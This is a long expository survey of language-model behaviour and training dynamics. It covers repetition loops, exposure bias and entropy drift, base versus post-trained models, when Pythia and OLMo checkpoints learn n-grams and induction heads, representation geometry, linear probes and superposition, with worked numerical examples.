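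Sampling becomes less likely to escape a repetition loop as the probability of repeating each token rises. If each token of a 12-token sentence has a probability of 0.5 of repeating, sampling reproduces the whole sentence about once in 4,000 attempts. At 0.9 per token it does so 28 per cent of the time, and at 0.99, 89 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore usually escapes early or not at all. Greedy decoding lacks this early chance to escape because it always chooses the highest-ranked token, even if that token's probability is only 0.3. It also writes sentences that were probable to begin with, and Xu and colleagues found that repetition raises the probability of such sentences fastest.

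They removed much of the repetition by continuing training on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that pushed the probability of each copy below that of the one before. Perplexity on ordinary text did not get worse.

It is less clear whether this repetition comes from the training text or from the network. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes earlier experiments in which models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, which is good evidence that data matters. But data doesn't seem to be the only cause. Vera Zúñiga started 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens, repeatedly took the most likely next token given only the last two, and recorded how often this ended in one token repeating forever. This happened in 43 per cent of runs with Pythia-160M and 5 per cent with GPT-Neo-125M,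 although both are transformers of similar size trained on the same corpus. This test is far from ordinary generation, however, and in four of six models the effect disappeared when the model could use the last 16 tokens.

Repetition may have no single cause. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that distinct mechanisms sustain it, and cites evidence that models, especially small ones, fall back on it when they are uncertain. Very early checkpoints also repeat themselves, before they have learned much else. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) finds that loops still occur in models trained to reason at length after pretraining, and that a higher temperature reduces the loops without correcting the learning errors that cause them.

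### Drift

A language model is trained to predict the next word of real text, but when it generates, it predicts from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Once the model chooses an odd word, the context is unlike anything in its training data, so it predicts less well and is more likely to choose another odd word.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, borrowed a result from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn by copying an expert. If the average error per step on real text is ε, the total error over *T* generated steps satisfies

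Tε ≤ total error ≤ T²ε

The lower limit applies when mistakes don't affect later steps, and the upper limit when one mistake can spoil everything after it. With an error of 0.001 per step and 500 steps, the limits are 0.5 and 250 expected mistakes, so a model with a very low loss could still write very bad pages.

Arora and colleagues tested where real models fall between these limits by having the smallest GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages to 512 tokens. The total error grew almost with the square of the length. With greedy decoding it was 61 per cent above the lower limit, and with sampling at temperature 1 it was 39 per cent above. The true probabilities of English are unknown, so they used a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, to estimate them, and that model may itself be unreliable on strange text. Other researchers have questioned how much exposure bias matters.

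If a model's probabilities were right, its average uncertainty while writing its own text, measured as entropy, would equal its loss on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy of GPT-2 and an older recurrent network changed over the course of a generated text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the test on base models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of their own continuations kept rising.

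Larger models drifted about as fast as small ones on prose, and noticeably more slowly on code. Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which the text derails whenever the generator emits a token that occurred only once in training. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, then after training on *m* tokens the chance of this at each step is proportional to

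m^(1/α − 1)

For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero, and more data barely lowers the derailment rate because it also brings more rare words. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33, so reducing the derailment rate tenfold would take about a thousand times more code. For stories, the predicted exponent is −0.10, and the same reduction would take ten billion times more text. The measured exponents roughly matched these predictions, but they came from only three datasets, and real models don't store counts of single words.

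Generated text drifts into incoherence when its entropy is too high and repeats itself when its entropy is too low, so lowering the temperature reduces drift but makes repetition more likely. It also raises the loss on human text, because the model then assigns too little probability to words that people do use. Cao and colleagues proved that a model could in principle correct its entropy without raising the loss, by making each candidate token less likely if it would lead to uncertain text later. However, the procedure requires too much computation to run.

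Post-trained models still drift if they have to keep writing, though their ability to end a text usually hides much of this drift. Roush and colleagues prevented ten of them from stopping before 16,000 tokens, and the quality of their stories, as graded by another model, fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5, even at temperature 1. When models could stop on their own, more than 90 per cent of long pieces stayed coherent and free of loops.

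### No fixed task or speaker

The third fault, continuing a request instead of answering it, can appear in text with no mistakes. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Ministral-3-8B, a model by the French company Mistral, on the same prompts. The base model continued the prompt "List three causes of World War I." as a page from a homework-help website, with user names, ID numbers, a date in November 2013 and a button for adding an answer. The printed output contains no causes of the war. The post-trained version treats such prompts as requests and answers with headings, bold type and numbered lists.

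The base model's continuation is a reasonable prediction. Its probabilities are in effect an average over the kinds of document, *d*, in which the prompt might occur:

p(next | prompt) = Σ_d p(d | prompt) · p(next | prompt, d)

If half of the documents that contain the line are worksheets, another question is a good prediction half of the time. The first few sampled tokens usually determine which kind of document the text becomes, because they make one kind much more probable than the others. If the prompt already looks like the start of an answer key, the result depends less on which tokens are sampled first. The speaker can also vary, since a line of dialogue could continue in the voice of either person or of a narrator.

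### How small a coherent model can be

If breadth is part of the difficulty, a model trained on a narrower range of text should need fewer weights. *TinyStories* (2023) tested this by training models on short stories, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that use only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. GPT-4 graded the models' output as a teacher would. Models with fewer than 10 million weights, or with a single transformer layer, wrote several paragraphs of consistent story in almost perfect grammar. Models trained on general text with about 125 million weights, such as GPT-2 small, rarely stay coherent for more than a few words.

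A language model can therefore write coherently without a large network or post-training. But the experiment doesn't show which restriction on the training data mattered most. Besides having a small vocabulary, the stories belong to one genre and come from two post-trained models, so a model trained on them rarely has to work out what kind of document it is continuing.

### What post-training changes

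Post-training gives the model a task to do and a speaker to write as, but it makes the model worse at predicting text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The RLHF versions had higher perplexity on news, scientific papers, web pages and even conversations with chat assistants. Further training on each kind of text did not close the gap.

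The RLHF models were far more certain on their own output. Their top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts, using settings that gave both kinds of model similar variety in wording. For each prompt, the most common 10-gram appeared in an average of 60 of the RLHF model's 100 replies. Those replies also shared long identical phrases in the same order, with different text between them, a pattern that was absent from the base model's replies.

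Li and colleagues interpret these "anchor spans" as an implicit plan. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the hidden states, gives this some support. It predicted the next few tokens of a model's own text more accurately for the RLHF model. But it predicted only about three tokens past the current one, and a probe would do better on predictable text even if the model had no plan. Although the replies follow a skeleton, a strong habit could also produce one.

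The same narrowing does harm when a task calls for variety. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions of it for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 answers from each. Base Llama came much closer to an even spread, while the version post-trained by Meta, Llama's developer, answered "7" most of the time. "7" was also base Llama's most common answer, by a smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

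The models also played rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their probabilities and counter their most likely move. The score is wins minus losses per 100 rounds, and a perfectly random player would average zero. The 70-billion-weight base model scored −15 and Meta's post-trained version scored −50. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original and the post-trained models' poems more pleasant.

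Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a stranger result about repetition in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*. They trained base models on just 2,000 passages of fiction, 20 times over, until the training loss was almost zero. This normally ruins a model, and by the usual measure it did, raising the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B on new text from 36 to 389. Yet the model's greedy output improved. When people compared 256-token texts, including the opening, with the human originals, the share they judged at least as good rose from 25.6 to 42.9 per cent. For the much smaller TinyLlama, it rose from 4.9 to 34.3 per cent. The models were not copying the fiction, since fewer than 2 per cent of their texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with it, and blocking such runs made little difference.

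Hyperfitted models rarely loop, even though they put most of their probability on one token, which is supposed to cause loops. Low entropy alone therefore can't explain repetition. Repetition seems to depend on which token ranks first, and the loss rewards that ranking only indirectly. Nobody has fully explained the effect. Training on the same passages in a different order changed about 30 per cent of the top-ranked tokens, and training on news instead of fiction raised the 8B model's average score from 41 to 66 per cent.

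### Selecting abilities or adding them

These results favour the view that post-training mostly selects from what a base model can already do. Carlsson and colleagues used 2,000 passages of fiction, about half a million tokens, with no instructions or ratings. That seems too little to teach a 70-billion-weight model to write. More likely, the model could already write well and greedy decoding failed to bring it out. Li and colleagues argue more directly that the RLHF model may hold a subset of the base model's information, because base models' hidden states predicted the RLHF model's text better than its hidden states predicted theirs. That comparison is weak, though, because RLHF text is easier for any model to predict.

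Selection alone doesn't explain some of the evidence. When Li and colleagues matched the RLHF model and the base model for variety, the RLHF model was still more certain of its own text than the base model was of its own, so it had learned something about its own behaviour that pretraining doesn't teach. Xu and colleagues' penalty also taught a model to lower the probability of a sentence with each repetition, where before it had raised it.

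The disagreement also depends on what counts as having an ability. If a problem takes 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 38,000 attempts. If post-training raises the figure to 99 per cent per step, it will succeed more than one time in three. Every correct step was already the base model's most likely choice, so one could call this selection, but a user would say the model had gained a new skill. The comparisons above mostly concern style, variety and repetition. They don't cover reinforcement learning on long problems in mathematics or programming, where such a gain would matter most.

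## The order in which models learn words, grammar and context, 2020 to 2026

Karpathy could watch his network learn because he trained it himself and sampled from it during training. Developers of large language models usually publish only the final weights, which reveal little about the order in which a model learned things. Since 2021, several groups have also published checkpoints from throughout the run, and researchers have used them to find when models learn word frequencies, short phrases and longer contexts.

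### Public checkpoints

The most widely used set is Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Its models have between 14 million and 12 billion weights, and each trained on about 300 billion tokens of English. According to Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the developers saved the weights at the start, at every power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, which makes 154 checkpoints per model. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens. The early checkpoints are close enough together to show changes that take only a few dozen steps. The smaller models each come in ten versions that started from different random weights.

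The Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo models for much longer, on trillions of tokens, but their checkpoints start later. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) lists the earliest checkpoint at 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for the related OLMoE. Pythia reaches 2 billion tokens at about step 1,000, and much of the learning described below happens before then. Most evidence about the first steps of training therefore comes from Pythia and from small models trained for the purpose.

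### From word frequencies to longer phrases

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, asked how closely a model's predictions resemble n-gram statistics at each point in training. They compared 1,418 model instances, counting every checkpoint separately. These came from Pythia, a set of GPT-2 models, and 18 small models they trained themselves, six for each of three architectures. The architectures were a transformer and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV, which work without attention and are closer to recurrent networks. All three architectures received the same text in the same order.

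The test words came from web sentences absent from the training data. For each word, Michaelov and colleagues compared the model's log-probability with five n-gram estimates, from the word's frequency (a 1-gram) to its probability after the four preceding words (a 5-gram). They took the n-gram counts from the model's training text. They also measured each word's semantic similarity to its context, as the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and the average vector of the context words. These vectors came from fastText, a successor to word2vec.

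In every model, agreement with word frequencies rose first, peaked and then fell. Agreement with 2-grams peaked next, followed by 3-grams, 4-grams and 5-grams. Larger models ended up about as close to the 5-gram statistics as small ones, or slightly closer, but moved further from word frequencies. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 small models correlated with each other at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. Attention therefore can't be the reason for this order, and Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may be the decisive factor.

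One simple reason why models would learn word frequencies first is that text contains more examples of them. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of a text and "the budget" occurs ten times per million words, a million words contain 50,000 examples of how common "the" is, but only ten of "budget" following it. Gradient steps from every kind of context also raise the logit of "the", so they reinforce each other, while a step that ties "budget" to a particular context helps only in similar ones.

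Within the first 10 to 100 training steps, the models began to show a correlation between semantic similarity and probability that lasted throughout training: words closer in meaning to their context tended to get higher probabilities. For Pythia, 10 to 100 steps is about 20 to 200 million tokens.

### What the 98 per cent figure means

Because common words also appear in common phrases, Michaelov and colleagues combined the measures in one regression:

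log p_model(w) ≈ a + b₁·log p(w) + b₂·log p(w | four preceding words) + b₃·similarity

The regression picks the numbers *a*, *b₁*, *b₂* and *b₃* that fit best at each checkpoint. At the peak, the three simple rules together explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. The peak comes early in training, when word frequency has its greatest influence. The fit then drops sharply but stays above 50 per cent, and it is lowest for the largest models.

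The 98 per cent figure thus describes a model that has learned little except which words are common. The later figures leave a lot unexplained. If a model's log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 3, explaining 98 per cent of the variance would leave a typical error of 3 × √0.02, or 0.42, which is a factor of 1.5 in the probability. Explaining 50 per cent would leave a typical error of 2.1, which is a factor of about 8. A factor of 8 can easily be the difference in probability between a word that suits the sentence and one that doesn't.

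The fit also doesn't show that a model stores n-gram counts. Common phrases are common partly because they are grammatical and make sense, so a model that had learned grammar and facts would also give them high probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues note that the three measures explain the largest Pythia models least in the same late period when those models start to do better than smaller ones on standard tests.

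### Models that start from different random weights

The first stages of training make models more alike, and the next ones make them less alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia models of the same size that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. They measured the difference between two models' predictions *p* and *q* in a given context with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

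KL(p, q) = Σ_v p(v)·ln [p(v)/q(v)]

The divergence between two models is zero when their predictions are identical. If one model gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" 0.2, while the other gives "dog" 0.2 and "cat" 0.8, the divergence is 0.8·ln 4 − 0.2·ln 4, or 0.83. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over 4,662 contexts, for models with five different random seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights.

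| Training steps | Tokens | Predictions | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Up to 34 million | Nearly uniform | Barely changes |
| 16 to 256 | Up to 0.5 billion | Approach word frequencies | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Up to 4 billion | Depend more and more on context | Falls sharply |
| From 2,000 | Over 4 billion | Make better use of long contexts | Rises slowly |

The loss kept falling even while the models' predictions diverged. This is possible because two predictions can both get closer to the true probability while getting further from each other. For example, if the true probability of a word is 0.5, two models that both give it 0.1 and later give it 0.4 and 0.6 have each become more accurate, though they no longer agree.

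The seeds' predictions diverged most for nouns, verbs and adjectives, which carry most of a text's meaning, and stayed close together for function words such as "the", "of" and "she". For rare tokens, the seeds ended further apart than they had been before training. The seeds of the smallest models never converged again, which suggests that these models lack the capacity to settle on a shared solution. Fehlauer and colleagues caution that Pythia's training uses warm-up, a common practice of starting with very small steps and gradually enlarging them, which may affect when the early phases occur.

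### How a model learns to copy from its context

The improvement from around step 2,000 coincides with one of the few mechanisms in language models that researchers can describe step by step. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, each with its own set of weights on earlier positions. An induction head is a head that continues a sequence in the way it went before. Suppose the text is "Dana Frost waved. Dana", with each word a single token. Predicting "Frost" takes two heads in different layers:

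1. In an earlier layer, a head at "Frost" attends to the token just before it and copies information about "Dana" into the hidden state at "Frost".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Dana" looks for a position whose hidden state records "Dana" as the preceding token. That position is "Frost", so the head attends to it and raises the logit of "Frost".

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. At first, "Frost" and the second "Dana" have no information in common, so the second head can't match them until the first head has copied information about the earlier "Dana" to the position of "Frost".

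A 2-gram learned from the training text would help here only if the name Dana Frost were common in that text. The induction head works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs. It also helps to explain the repetition loops of base models, because after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" it makes "sat on the mat" more likely.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads appear suddenly. They measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply within a short window early in training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss, which otherwise fell smoothly, showed a small bump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts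 the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, though another account of the same work gives 1 to 3 billion.

Induction heads and in-context learning can appear at the same time without having the same cause. Removing the induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, this shows only that in-context learning depends on them in the finished model. A better test changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. One-layer models then developed in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and in deeper models the jump in in-context learning came earlier. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size, but described their evidence for large models as correlational.

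### What later work changed about induction heads

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing is predictable. They trained many small models with different batch sizes, *B*, the number of texts the model processes per step, and different context sizes, *C*, the number of tokens in each text. The number of steps before induction heads start to form closely followed

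steps ≈ 570,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23 per cent, but each step then uses twice as many tokens, so the heads appear after 55 per cent more text. Pythia processes 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per step, for which the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion weights. The formula also explains why the OLMo checkpoints come too late to show the heads forming.

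Xu's measurements on Pythia 1B fit this estimate. At step 512, the head that later became the strongest induction head attended to the right token about 4 times as much as to an average token. By step 3,000, this ratio had risen to 172. At least one head in the model had already passed a ratio of 125 by step 1,000.

For induction heads to form, copying must also help the model predict the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they could set how often a token *A* returns after an earlier pair *A B*, and how often *B* then follows again. Induction heads formed when 10 per cent of tokens were such returns and *B* followed in 30 per cent of cases. They never formed when *B* followed in only 10 per cent of cases, even if 90 per cent of tokens were returns. In ordinary text, they also failed to form when the context was 16 tokens or fewer, probably because so short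 a context contains too few repeated pairs.

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, argue that the text also needs a hierarchy. They trained identical models on two artificial languages. In the first, each token depended on the few tokens before it. The second used a grammar in which documents contain sections, sections contain sentences, and sentences contain subjects, verbs and objects. Induction heads formed only with the second language, at about 6,000 steps.

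This seems to contradict the finding that repeated pairs in a text with only local dependencies are enough. A likely explanation is that only Aoyama and colleagues put extra repetition into their flat language. In Rohweder and colleagues' version, a pair that has occurred once in a document is no more likely to occur there again than the general statistics imply, so copying adds nothing to what the model has already learned about pairs. Hierarchy may matter in real text largely because it produces extra repetition, as when a document about Dana Frost keeps mentioning her.

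The heads that do the copying also change during training. Xu compared the induction heads in three models with about a billion active weights at two points, when such heads first appeared and at the end of training. Of the heads found at either point, only about a third were found at both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads at first attended to the right token more than 150 times as much as to an average one. By the end, one attended to it 3 times as much and the other only as much as to an average token. An ability can persist while different parts of the network take it over, so finding a head in the final model doesn't reveal which head first learned the task.

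Induction heads clearly contribute to in-context learning, but they don't account for all of it, and the proposal that they account for most of it in large models has less support. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small models and found that copying from the context got worse. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. Aoyama and colleagues also cite evidence that a different set of heads handles tasks the model has to infer from a few worked examples.

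### Abilities that arrive at random times

Baherwani and colleagues studied when individual abilities appear in Pythia models trained with different seeds. In one task, the text lists the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and the right continuation is "9". They counted a model as having the ability once "9" was its most likely next token. The point in training when this happened varied widely from seed to seed. Some of the smallest models never gained the ability, while all ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also gained it earlier on average.

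The probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues recorded where the attention heads attended in the checkpoint just after a jump. They then ran the checkpoint from just before the jump and forced some of its heads to attend to the same positions, leaving all other weights unchanged. Changing the 16 most influential heads in this way recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the network was therefore largely ready before the jump, and the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

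An attention head has trouble learning which tokens to attend to because it starts by attending to all of them about equally. With 1,000 earlier tokens, the one that matters contributes about a thousandth of the average, so its effect on the loss is hard to detect. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which each output bit depends on 3 particular bits out of 16. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the model found the right bits for another output. When they added a bias that directed attention to the right bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

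Larger models acquired these abilities earlier, but model size had no effect on when induction heads formed. The two findings may be compatible, because the studies measured different events. Aoyama and colleagues dated the first rise in a head's attention to the right token, while Baherwani and colleagues dated the point at which the right answer ranked first. A rise from 50,000th place to second is a large improvement, but it doesn't count as success on the second measure. Aoyama and colleagues also found that accuracy rose somewhat later than attention did. Larger models may start to learn the pattern at about the same time as small ones and need less time to turn it into a correct answer.

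### How spread out the hidden states are

Another way to follow training is to look at all of a model's hidden states together. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, ran thousands of texts through each checkpoint and collected the final hidden state at the last token of each. These vectors form a cloud of points. A standard calculation finds the directions in which the cloud varies and gives each one an eigenvalue, σ, which is the variance along that direction. RankMe then estimates how many directions the cloud really uses:

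RankMe = exp(−Σ_i p_i·ln p_i), where p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

If a cloud has only two directions and they have equal variance, each *p* is 0.5 and RankMe is 2. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.325 and RankMe is 1.38. At 0.99 and 0.01, RankMe is 1.06, so the second direction adds little to RankMe, although it still exists.

In Pythia and OLMo-2 models, RankMe fell, rose and fell again while the loss went steadily down.

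During the warm-up phase, RankMe falls sharply as the hidden states line up along a few dominant directions, and the model gives similar predictions in very different contexts. As a result, OLMo-2-7B's output at step 1,000, after about 4 billion tokens, was still repetitive and had little to do with the prompt. Li and colleagues compare it to echolalia, the involuntary repetition of words.

During the expansion phase, RankMe rises two- to threefold, and the model's predictions increasingly agree with those of an n-gram model that uses the longest matching run of words in the training data. On the test questions, 89 per cent of these matches were five tokens or shorter, so the model is mainly learning short phrases.

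During compression, RankMe falls as variance concentrates in the leading directions again. Agreement with the n-gram model levels off or declines slightly, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rises steeply. Some OLMo-2 models later go through further rounds of expansion and compression.

The model still uses low-variance directions after compression. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia-1B's hidden states, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 84 to 23 per cent, slightly below chance for four options. Removing only those ten left accuracy at 85 per cent, so they held almost no information necessary for this test.

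Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a very small model that they could analyse mathematically. The model first separated the common tokens, which expanded the cloud. By the time it began separating the rare ones, it had no unused dimensions left and had to encode them along directions that were already large. Compression began only if some tokens were much more common than others and the hidden states had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. Otherwise, the cloud kept expanding. Real language models meet both conditions, but the small model has no attention and no layers, and Li and colleagues call their evidence on real models mainly correlational.

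The measure is also relevant to whether post-training selects abilities or adds them. Instruction tuning and preference alignment increased RankMe in an 8-billion-weight model, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced it. On competition mathematics, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the earlier model when each had 16 attempts, but fewer when each had 256. It had become more reliable on problems the earlier model could sometimes solve, but its attempts were less varied, so it missed others that the earlier model occasionally solved. In this case, reinforcement learning seems to have mostly selected abilities the model already had.

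### From phrases to longer passages

The n-gram results stop at five words, but coherent text depends on much longer stretches. Rohweder and colleagues showed part of what happens beyond that point by using an artificial grammar, which let them know the exact structure of every sentence. By about 4,000 steps, the model put nearly all of its probability on tokens that the grammar allowed next. It represented the larger structure of a sentence only later, when distances between its hidden states came to match distances in the parse tree, the diagram of which words and phrases belong together.

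*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) offers a theory of why models need more data to learn larger structures. The theory concerns diffusion models, which generate a whole text or image by gradually removing noise, rather than models that predict the next token. Favero trained diffusion models on data from simple grammars in which large units consist of smaller ones. The number of examples they needed grew as a power of the length of the data. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by a fixed factor, whereas it squares the number of possible entries in a table of n-grams. The growth is slower because the models learn small pieces first and then combine them.

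If next-token models learn in the same way, they should produce coherent sentences before coherent paragraphs, and stay coherent over longer passages as they train on more text. The rising n-gram lengths and the late gains on factual questions both fit this prediction, but they are indirect evidence because neither measures how long a generated passage stays coherent.

### Does grammar come before meaning?

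Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, conclude that models learn grammatical forms well before the meanings of words settle. They wrote 32 pairs of endings, such as "She loves him." and "She loves his.", and tracked the probability of each at checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 3. In Pythia, the correct forms began to gain probability within the first 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. For meaning, they compared each word's vector with its vector at the end of training. The similarity began rising well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion.

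Michaelov and colleagues, by contrast, found a link with semantic similarity within 10 to 100 training steps, or at most about 200 million tokens in Pythia. Taken at face value, the other study's results place the start of meaning many times later in training.

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measured semantics by each word vector's similarity to its own final version, which shows how far the vector still has to move. This differs from measuring how the vectors are arranged relative to one another, because they can move a long way without changing their arrangement. Suppose "cat" is at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0.8, 0.6) early in training, so their cosine is 0.8. If both then turn by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), their cosine with each other is still 0.8, but each has a cosine of zero with its earlier self. By Abkenar and colleagues' measure, the early model would have no semantics, although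 it already placed "cat" near "dog". The measure shows when word vectors become stable, and meaning could be present long before that.

The early semantic signal may not come from the use of context. According to Fehlauer and colleagues, predictions hardly depend on context until about step 256, so before then a model can't be making much use of what a sentence is about. Some words, such as "people", are fairly close in meaning to almost any context, and a model could favour them whatever the sentence. The regression controls for word frequency but not for this general closeness in meaning. Pairing each word with the context of a different sentence would show how much of the signal depends on the actual context.

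The point at which models learn grammar is also uncertain. Pythia models reach 100 million tokens at about step 48, when their predictions are just moving from uniform to matching word frequencies. The probability of any common ending rises at that point, whether or not the model has learned a rule. Even at the end of training, all the Pythia models preferred "my" to "mine" after "This book is", presumably because "is my" is so common. The levelling-off between 1 and 10 billion tokens is better evidence of grammar, since by then the models favoured the correct forms by a factor of about 30 on average.

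A fair comparison would test meaning in the same way as grammar. "The pilot landed the plane" and "The pilot landed the plate" are both grammatical, and a model that gives the first a higher probability must have learned something about pilots. Researchers could test a model on many such pairs, with equally common endings, and on pairs that test grammar at the same checkpoints to see which preference appears first. Neither study did this. Researchers could also track individual features across checkpoints, though when a feature seems to appear depends partly on the method used to detect it.

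## Concepts found as directions inside trained models, 2018 to 2025

To follow a concept through training, researchers first need a way to find it in a model's hidden states, because outputs alone are poor evidence that the model represents it. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" may represent the subject as plural, or it may only have learned that "are" often comes soon after "keys".

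### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for one property at a time. To test for plural subjects, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves the hidden state *h* at some layer, and labels each sentence as singular or plural. The probe is a direction *w* and a number *b*, fitted so that

p(plural) = σ(w·h + b)

matches the labels. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the probe also works on new sentences, the layer holds the information in a form that one dot product can extract. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful classifier could work out the property for itself from whatever the hidden state contains.

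*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method and found that classes became easier to separate with each deeper layer, even though the model was trained to separate them only at the last layer. In language models, researchers usually fit a probe after every layer and compare the probes, as *LPASS* (2025) describes. They have probed for properties as different as the number of lines in a program and whether the model is making something up.

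The main weakness of probes is that a model may not use the information they find. Suppose the plural information lies along *w*, but every later layer takes dot products only with vectors at right angles to *w*. The probe could be right every time even though changing that information would never change the output. A better test is to remove everything along *w*, by scaling *w* to length one and replacing *h* with *h* − (w·h)w, and then let the model continue. If it still writes "are", it didn't need that direction, though it may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. A probe's score also needs a comparison with one from an untrained network, since random weights preserve some information about the input.

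### The linear representation hypothesis

A successful probe suggests that a concept corresponds to a direction. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. In its weak form, it holds that models represent many concepts as directions. In its strong form, it holds that they represent all of them this way, so that every hidden state is a sum

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each *W* is the direction of one feature and each *x* is how strongly that feature is present.

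There are good reasons to expect models to represent concepts as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that most of a network's computation consists of linear functions. A later layer can read a direction with a single dot product, as the readout does when it computes a logit. Strong evidence, including many successful probes and interventions, also supports the weak form.

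These results don't establish the strong form of the claim, that models store all their concepts as directions. Methods that search for directions can only find directions, so they would produce much the same list of successes if models stored only a tenth of their concepts this way. A model can also follow a rule without representing it anywhere. For example, it might write "an" before vowel sounds because thousands of weights each make "an" slightly more likely there, without any direction representing the rule.

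### Three features in two dimensions

Another problem for the hypothesis is the limited number of dimensions in a hidden state. A hidden state in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, so at most 768 directions can be at right angles to each other, but a model of English needs far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues showed how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition.

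Take three features and two dimensions, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the feature's direction and the hidden state, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Features present | Hidden state | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
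| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature present alone is recovered perfectly. Two present together are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore suits features that are rarely present. If each of the three is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 5 per cent of the cases where at least one is present. That share rises to 57 per cent if each is present half the time.

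Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of features and recover them. Given five features, two dimensions and frequent activity, a network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare enough, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never gained from storing more features than dimensions. To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

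D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

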